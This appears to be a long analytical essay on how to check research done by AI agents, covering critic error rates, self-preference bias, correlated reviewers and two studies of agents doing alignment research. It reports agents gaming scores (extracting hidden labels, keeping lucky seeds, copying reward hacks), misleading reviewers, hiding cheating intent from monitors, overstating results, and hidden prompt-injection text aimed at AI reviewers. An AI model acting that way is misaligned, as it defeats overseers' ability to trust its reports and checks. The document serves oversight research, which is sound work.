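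False-alarm rates are harder to measure than detection rates because no real paper is certain to be free of errors. The critics in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of these objections may have been about real mistakes that the authors never noticed. An expert has to examine the objections to find out, which takes much more time than planting errors.

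AI critics have sometimes been accurate when tested on mathematics papers. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen papers in familiar research areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes were real in all five. But a critic whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of being right in five cases out of five.

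### The supposed astrophysics errors

In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post described an index of 150,000 papers and an audit of 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the check of about 50,000 papers looked for signs such as copied text, retractions and phrases left behind by chatbots, and found very little. The 872 errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers, the 200 most cited plus 459 added later.

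Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to check some of the errors the AI had reported in papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time. The AI's objection was that the paper's simulations matched observations only because the paper mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous, but it had evidence behind it and was not an error. The AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on one calibration that specialists generally avoid. Durrett concluded that many of the 872 reported errors were the AI's own mistakes.

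A few examples from papers that one expert happened to know aren't enough to estimate what share of the 872 flags is wrong, but they show that nobody with the right expertise had checked the list before its author published the total. The total is also weak evidence of errors in the papers. If each of the 659 papers contained 100 claims that a critic could question, a false-alarm rate of 1.3% would produce about 860 flags even if every paper were faultless.

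A random sample would be much more informative. If experts examined 50 of the 872 objections and found that half were real, the true share would probably lie between 36% and 64%. They could start with objections that a computation can settle. The fourth on the list was that a method for simulating supernovae does not conserve momentum exactly, contrary to its authors' claim. Somebody could simulate one explosion with the method and compare the total momentum before and after. Whether a simulation "matches" observations is a question of degree, so a critic's objection to that kind of claim is only an opinion.

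Critics should also report how serious each error is, because counting all errors equally can make a literature look much worse than it is. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports the results of an AI search for counterexamples in 793 mathematics papers. The search found problems in about 60% of them, but many were gaps in the literal wording of a statement whose intent was clear, or errors that were simple to fix. Only 41 papers, about 5%, had a central claim that needed reworking.

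### Fooling the critic

The error rates so far apply only when nobody is trying to deceive the critic. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as an order to give only positive reviews. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters that a human reader wouldn't notice. A year later, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) described the problem as still unsolved.

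Hidden text is fairly easy to defend against, because the overseer can give the critic only what a person would see on the page. Persuasive writing is harder to remove. An agent can write in its report that it checked for clustering and found none, and a critic that accepts this may not check for clustering itself.

An agent can also learn what its critic misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which a verifier, a program or model that judges answers, supplies the reward. The damage from the verifier's errors depended less on their rate than on whether the model in training could find and repeat them. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the model could exploit answers that the verifier wrongly accepted, learning stalled or collapsed. The verifier's errors also changed as the model improved, so the verifier's accuracy before training was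 a poor guide to its accuracy later.

The same can happen without any training if an agent can consult the critic before it submits a report. Suppose a critic misses a particular error one time in ten, at random. An agent that shows the critic the same report up to ten times, changing only the wording, has about a 65% chance of getting it past the critic. The overseer should therefore run the final check with a critic that the agent can't consult, and log every earlier attempt.

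The division of labour in CriticAL gives some protection, because persuasive writing cannot change a p-value. But it protects much better against false objections than against missed ones. A fooled critic can propose 24 statistics that the claim will easily pass, and the computation will find no fault in any of them. An agent that controls the data file or the simulation program can also corrupt the computation. To measure how far the agent's writing can influence the verdict, the overseer can make two copies of a report with the same planted error, add a hidden instruction or a false assurance to one of them, and compare how often the critic finds the error in each.

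## When the system that did the research also checks it

The most convenient critic for an agent's report is the agent itself, which already has the project's files and context. Self-criticism means criticism of a finding by the system that produced it, or by another copy of the same model. Early results were discouraging. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a 2024 paper reporting that language models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. A 2024 survey found that models could use their own feedback successfully only on tasks unusually well suited to it.

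Models have improved a great deal since then, and agents now catch some of their own mistakes. But the critic may still fail in several ways, which need different remedies. It may lack the same knowledge the researcher lacked, choose the wrong checks, favour its own work, or have learned in training to approve of whatever sounds convincing.

### The critic lacks the same knowledge

Suppose the overseer asks the agent to check the statistics in its sycophancy report. The agent treated the 200 prompts as unrelated because it overlooked the templates. If it overlooks them again, even an honest check will miss the error. The agent will repeat the calculation, get p = 0.035 again and report that the result holds.

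In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether language models could recognise their own mistakes. Tsui showed each model errors it had made and left uncorrected, in mathematics and in factual answers, as if a user had written them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors. They may have been able to catch some of the others, so these figures don't measure ignorance exactly. Tsui also worked mainly with open models that don't reason at length before answering, and current agents probably do better.

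Outside information can fill such a gap. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research system that chose a problem in coding theory, which was to find the largest set of 16-bit words that a receiver can still tell apart after any two bits of each are lost. The agent that chose the problem cited a 2026 paper that gave the record as 215 words. A second agent, the auditor, found a public leaderboard with sets of up to 223 words, downloaded the largest and confirmed that it was valid. *Infinity Machine* acknowledges that without this search, the system would have rediscovered a public solution and claimed a record. The auditor could not have found the leaderboard by rereading the draft report.

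### The researcher chooses the checks

An agent that knows how to find a fault can still fail to look for it. In the sycophancy project, the agent could recount the 60 sycophantic answers, recompute the p-value and truthfully report that both checks passed, without testing the effect of picking the best of 20 methods.

Even when an agent seeks criticism, it decides how to respond. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

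The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or invented. They also presented negative results as meaningful when the experiments were too small to detect much.

Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from a subordinate agent and from outside AI tools. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the self-review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither changed its approach fundamentally after that, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. They also ignored explicit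 instructions about how often to ask for reviews.

So these critics found real problems but changed little. Two papers can't show how common this is, and since both were bad, they can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. The original authors also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

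An overseer should therefore ask for the reviews as well as the final report, and check whether the agent ran a new experiment to address each serious objection or only added text to the report.

### The critic favours its own work

Researchers had found by 2024 that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to rate it more highly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this also happens when the criteria leave no room for taste. Twelve models judged one another's work on requirements that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a particular test. For each judge, the researchers calculated

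self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that it wrongly passed) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passed)

A ratio above 1 means the judge is more lenient with itself. On the coding tests, most judges had ratios significantly above 1. The ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. On the simpler writing instructions, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

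Part of the ratio of 20 could come from ignorance rather than favouritism. GPT-5 seldom misjudged code. When it wrote a faulty program, it had probably misunderstood the problem, and it may have misunderstood it again as a judge. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after they adjust for difficulty and the quality of the judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a similar adjustment by comparing each judge with models of matching ability. This removed about 99% of the measured self-preference on one set of mathematics problems, but on a broad multiple-choice test, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

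Hiding who wrote the report helps against favouritism and does nothing about ignorance. An overseer can test for favouritism by submitting the same faulty claim twice, once as the critic's own work and once as somebody else's. Tsui did this with planted errors in 14 open models and defined the blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer) / (share corrected in a user's message)

A model that corrected 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer would have a blind spot of 65%, because 28% is 65% lower than 80%. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct the errors, since they did so when the errors appeared in a user's message.

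### The critic learned from the same reward

If training has rewarded an agent for convincing reports, a copy of it acting as a critic may also judge reports by how convincing they are. Both would then favor a smooth account of a significant result over an awkward account of an uncertain one.

The evidence for this is indirect. Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. In typical training sets for models that don't reason at length, the median example answer contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median numbers of such words were 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. This shows that training influences whether a model criticises itself, but this training used examples and did not reward persuasive reports.

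*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents write machine-learning papers. The agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures. Only one attempt produced a finished paper, and the researchers had to go through it with an agent to tone down its claims. The tendency to declare success could come from rewards for pleasing reports or from imitating published papers, which rarely describe failures.

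Training can also teach concealment directly. In 2025, Baker and colleagues used a monitor to check a model's reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

One experiment points the other way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained three small models to judge which of two answers people prefer. After training, the models' mistakes coincided slightly less often. The models were small and learned to judge, not to write reports, so the result isn't conclusive. A better test would compare an agent's critiques of the same faulty reports before and after reward training, but only the agent's developer could run it.

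### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

The obvious remedy is a second reviewer, but its value depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of errors that the two reviewers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's. Then

share that both miss = q₁ × q₂ + ρ × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂))

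If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 16% |
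| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Correlation between reviewers' misses matters even more when the reviewers are better. If each misses 2% of errors, two independent reviewers would both miss 0.04%, while two whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would both miss 1%, about 25 times as many.

Correlations of this size do occur. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers, choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

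For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would supply the same information is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. Adding similar models could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

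These were quick judgements on short texts, and some of Kohli's models are now old, so an overseer shouldn't assume the same correlations for reviews of research. The overseer can easily measure them by giving both critics the same planted errors and counting how many they both miss.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors because they saw the same evidence, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose that 10% of errors leave no trace in the report, so that everyone who reads only the report misses them, and that two readers independently miss 11% of the rest. Each reader misses 20% of all errors, and both miss 11%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between their misses. A hundred such readers would still miss 10%.

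### Where self-criticism works

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad and colleagues, reports the largest test so far, with 936 research agents. Thirty-five laboratories ran the agents, about two-thirds of which used Claude models. Over twelve weeks, the agents shared a server for their papers, reviewed one another's work and started a journal.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. When agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

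Such checks can fail when referees read only the text of a submission, as the journal's referees did. In one test, they identified the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. The referees could therefore hardly distinguish flawed reports from corrected ones.

During a pause in the refereeing, the agent that edited the journal read the code behind three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious discrepancy in each between what the code did and what the paper claimed. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. The editor posted a warning. Less than two minutes later, another agent audited its own submission, found that the model under test had seen some of the answers, and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers,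 the model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer significantly better than chance.

Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Criticisms that the referees had rated major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and those rated minor did so in 24 of 120. The ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but the editor had to run the scripts to find out which criticisms overturned the conclusion.

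The agent that withdrew its paper was checking its own work, with the same knowledge and training as before. It succeeded because it couldn't choose how accurate the model would be without the leaked answers. The text-only referees had only what the authors had chosen to write. This suggests that self-criticism can be trusted only if the check brings in information that the author of the claim did not control. That information can come from a rerun, a raw log or a public leaderboard, but not from rereading the report.

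Meeting this standard doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. The agents in the study sometimes misread their experimental results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance.

A model can sometimes improve its answer without new information. When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after a model's mistaken answer, the blind spot shrank by 89%. A prompt to reconsider can help a model that already has the knowledge it needs, but the overseer can't tell from outside whether it does. This kind of reflection is therefore useful for improving a draft, but the overseer shouldn't trust a draft just because the model has reconsidered it.

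Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research. The scores came from two AI judges that read only the text, so the comparison deserves some caution. All 21 text-only judging set-ups the researchers examined failed a basic test with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

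### Ways to make a check more independent

An overseer can separate the critic from the researcher in several ways, and can combine them.

| Method | What it changes | What the critic may still share with the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The critic no longer sees the conversation that produced the work | The model's knowledge, preferences and training |
| Different model | Some of the knowledge and training | Blind spots common to most models, and the same evidence |
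| Different evidence | The critic sees logs, new data or outside records | Mistakes in interpreting what it sees |
| Program that runs a test | Wording can't influence the result | The choice of test, and any faults in the data |
| Human expert | Knowledge, incentives and the power to reject the work | The evidence, if the expert reads only the report |

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the first two methods. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them in the same conversation or in a new one, and three models from OpenAI and Google reviewed them too. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were correct.

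A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a review in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for a second look in the same conversation scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh session. Song's earlier paper had reported a clear benefit from fresh sessions, but a later audit cast doubt on one of the original runs. Most of that run's supposed findings appeared word for word in the script that created its result files, so Song could not confirm that they were real reviews and excluded them.

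A different model seemed to help more. In the main comparison, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of these, so together they found 85, or 57%. They both missed 65, whereas two independent reviewers with the same detection rates would both have missed about 54. The correlation between the two models' misses was about 0.31. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 errors, or 43%, the same number GPT-5.4 found alone.

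That last figure makes the result hard to interpret, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and a small Google model scored no higher than Claude when reviewing itself. The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage, because the scoring program looked for words that matched Korean descriptions of the planted errors, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English. When Song repeated the comparison on older public data, a mixed pair did no better than a pair from the same model.

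Hossain and colleagues give another reason not to rely on using a checker from a different developer. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. The correlation between leading models and much weaker open ones was only 0.07, but a weak model's errors may differ mainly because it makes many more of them. On one of two datasets, the majority verdict of a panel of leading models and five weak judges was less accurate than that of three leading models alone.

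A new critic can also just be stricter or more lenient than the old one. In *Beyond fabrication*, a second judge using a different model and different software passed twice as many of the 30 regraded papers as the official judge. An overseer who changes critics should therefore measure the new one's error rates before comparing their verdicts.

Giving the checker different evidence would probably help more than using a different model. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites audits of two open research systems that had chosen favourable benchmarks, selected results after seeing test scores, or used invented data without disclosing it. An AI auditor detected these faults far more reliably from the logs and code than from the papers. Another copy of the same agent, given the log, might well check the sycophancy result better than a stronger model without the log.

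Running a test goes further than having a critic read the work, because the result doesn't depend on how the critic reads it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recommends pairing a model that reads the work with checks that a computer executes. The overseer, or a critic that the agent doesn't direct, should choose the checks, because otherwise the agent can choose ones it will pass.

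Review by a human expert takes the most resources, and an expert shown only a summary can miss a great deal, as the reviewers of the slanted immigration analyses did. The original authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge whether the evidence answered them. They could also reject the papers outright, which the agents' own critics could not. Such experts are scarce and each review took days, so an overseer might reserve them for questions that no program can answer, such as whether the 200 prompts measure what people mean by sycophancy.

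### Teammates who copy a cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives overseers a strong reason not to count each teammate's approval of a finding as an independent check.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent's instructions were not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report a problem that it couldn't solve as described. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

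When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If three agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all three would cheat about once in 3,000 cases. If each had a 94% chance, all three would cheat 83% of the time, and their agreement would be almost no evidence that the work was sound.

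In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. The record showed them a method that worked, even though it also showed that the reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents where the record had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

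A warning from an honest teammate helped if it came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% once the record had marked it as accepted.

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so an overseer shouldn't assume that any developer's agents are immune. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Agents might copy a questionable statistical choice more readily because it looks less like cheating, or they might copy it less readily.

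Starting afresh helped more here than it did in Song's experiment. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. An overseer can therefore choose checkers from outside the team and give them the raw files without the team's discussion or earlier verdicts. Vaid also suggests removing rejected cheats from the shared record, though nobody has yet tested whether that stops cheating from spreading.

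## Checking findings about alignment

Teams of AI agents already do alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, and read one another's results as they work. Anthropic published two studies of such teams in 2026. Like the agent in the sycophancy example, these agents looked for better training methods while a program scored each attempt. Both studies describe the faults in enough detail to show which checks found them and which missed them.

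### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model plays the teacher and labels training examples, making some mistakes. A stronger model, the student, has to learn the task from those labels without learning the mistakes. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

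PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

The main task was to judge which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited attempts turned their test set into a validation set, which helps to choose a method and so cannot give an unbiased estimate of its performance.

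The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks, changing only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, still twice the human result. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code. The 0.94 is better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents hadn't developed the method on the mathematics data.

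A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gave a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect the signal from the model was too weak because they asked it only to choose A or B, without reasoning first. The summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective one, but the full write-up says it was a method that scored 0.78 on the chat data. If the write-up is right, the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97.

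The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and told the student to choose it. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or sorted them by which model had written them. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model. Others extracted the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose.

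| Weakness | What exposed it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A method needed a skill that the student lacked in coding | Trying it on coding data | The chat test data, including data from new sources |
| A method gave no clear gain on a production model | Trying it on Claude Sonnet 4 | Every test on small models |
| Agents got answers without using the teacher | Examining how the methods worked | The score, even on test questions of a different difficulty |
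| Agents kept the luckiest seed | Examining what the agents had tried | The score, and any practical limit on submissions |
| Agents extracted hidden labels | Examining what the agents had submitted | Keeping the labels on a separate server |

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours, because the agents budgeted their attempts under looser limits. Anthropic replies that the tricks don't invalidate the results, since the researchers caught and disqualified the entries that used them. This resolves the doubt about the tricks they caught, but not about any they missed. The best protection against those is to test on datasets that played no part in the search, as Wen and colleagues recommend.

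### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

The second study, published in August, had more of the safeguards that the first lacked. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with harmful requests. For each kind, five agents shared a leaderboard and tried to improve a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

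A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five such benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score ∛(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 43%. No progress on any one benchmark would make the overall score zero, so an agent couldn't score well by doing well on only one.

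Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, with no results in it. The system froze the text and published it with the score, so the agent couldn't revise its explanation to suit the outcome. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. The agents had no access to the benchmark questions.

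For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues had one further benchmark that the agents never knew about, and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a behavioural audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge scores the worst thing the tested model does. Petri had played no part in choosing the method, so it could serve as an independent test.

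The share of the gap that the winning methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. The top method on each of the ten leaderboards beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks. If the winners had only been lucky, each would have had about an even chance of doing this, and the chance of all ten doing it would have been about 1 in 1,000. The winning methods also did better than the untrained models in nearly all the Petri audits, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

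That is good evidence that the agents found methods that work, but weaker evidence about how well the methods would work elsewhere. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of unseen games from a collection the agents were already trying to improve on. The tests on larger models reused the hidden benchmarks that had helped choose the methods. This probably gave the methods only a small advantage, because the choice was only among the top three.

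### Criticising the August study

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers worked on. But the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones, so it overstates the winner's quality, just as the best of 20 did in the sycophancy report. The researchers also had no chance to see results and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

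A follow-up suggests that ranking at the top of a leaderboard may mean little. For two kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
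| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already achieved nearly all the gain in safety. Chen and colleagues compared four methods for each of two problems, which is too few to tell whether the gains stop there or continue too slowly to measure. An overseer could accept that this kind of training makes the models safer but still doubt that the top-ranked method is better than dozens of its rivals.

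**The capability check.** Training can make a model safer by making it worse at everything, so the evaluator also tested mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. It rejected a method only if the 95% interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model's. The instruction test had 200 prompts. For a model that scores around 70%, the margin of each interval is

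1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 points. The score must therefore fall by nearly 13 points before the two intervals separate. At 80%, it must fall by 11, and Chen and colleagues themselves say that the check misses drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Testing the difference directly would have been more sensitive. Its margin is √2 × 6.4 ≈ 9 points, and comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt would probably reduce it further.

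The better test might have changed some verdicts. The instruction score fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues note that each drop lies within its interval, but ten drops out of ten are hard to put down to chance. Some of the ten methods started from the same untrained model, so one lucky score before training could make several methods look harmful. If training had no real effect, a model used for three methods would outscore all three versions by luck with probability 1/4. For a model used for two methods the probability is 1/3, and for one method it is 1/2. One model had three methods, three had two and one had one, which gives

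1/4 × (1/3)³ × 1/2 = 1/216

or about 0.5%. The methods very probably do make the models somewhat worse at following instructions. In the abstract of the PDF, Chen and colleagues describe the methods as "preserving" general capability. The web version has "largely preserving", which is closer to the evidence.

After the runs, AI monitors searched the agents' logs, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

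Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, and it also approved the code and made the final decision on each suspected case of cheating. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model from the same company, did the first scan. Nobody reported how many planted cheats this system would catch, so 2.4% is better read as a minimum. If the monitors caught half the cheating, the true figure would be about 5%, and the missed cases might not resemble the ones they caught. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, but they accept that an agent that optimized harder for its score could tamper with the evaluation or select its runs. They propose testing monitors against simulated misaligned agents and training research agents to be easier to monitor.

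In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time Sonnet 5 was optimising the score on the Petri audit, so Petri was no longer an independent test. A new audit, with other scenarios and a judge from another developer, would show how much of the 65% is real. Chen and colleagues caution that they measured only ten kinds of misbehaviour, and that none of their experiments shows whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

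### Research that has no clear test

The researchers in both studies deliberately chose problems that a program could score. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research can't be scored this way. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree about what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define one. The dangerous tasks are those where people's judgement is also systematically wrong. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one may be such a task.

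The argument holds even if agents aren't trying to deceive anybody. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody looks for because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for hidden motives under the file name "scheming_test.py", which the model under test can read. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors, but developers of a dangerous AI system might discover them only after deploying it.

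The August study contains a small example of errors concentrating where a check is weakest. The agents had no reason to preserve a model's ability to follow instructions beyond what the capability check required, and several winning methods lost nearly as much of it as the check allowed. The same thing happened in two week-long runs on larger models, where Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On a ten-point scale, one winner cleared that limit by 0.001 and the other only just met it. This could happen without any agent planning it, because many methods traded helpfulness for safety scores, and the best-scoring methods that passed tended to be those that had traded as much as the check allowed.

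Ordinary measurement revealed these drops, though. Chen and colleagues published the drops themselves, and anybody can test the models on more prompts. This supports the more hopeful case that *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research. The first only has to raise a number. In the second, "normal science", people judge whether experiments support a hypothesis. In the third, conceptual research, they have little to go on except thinking about it. Much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith would first use agents for a great deal of this empirical work, including work on better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

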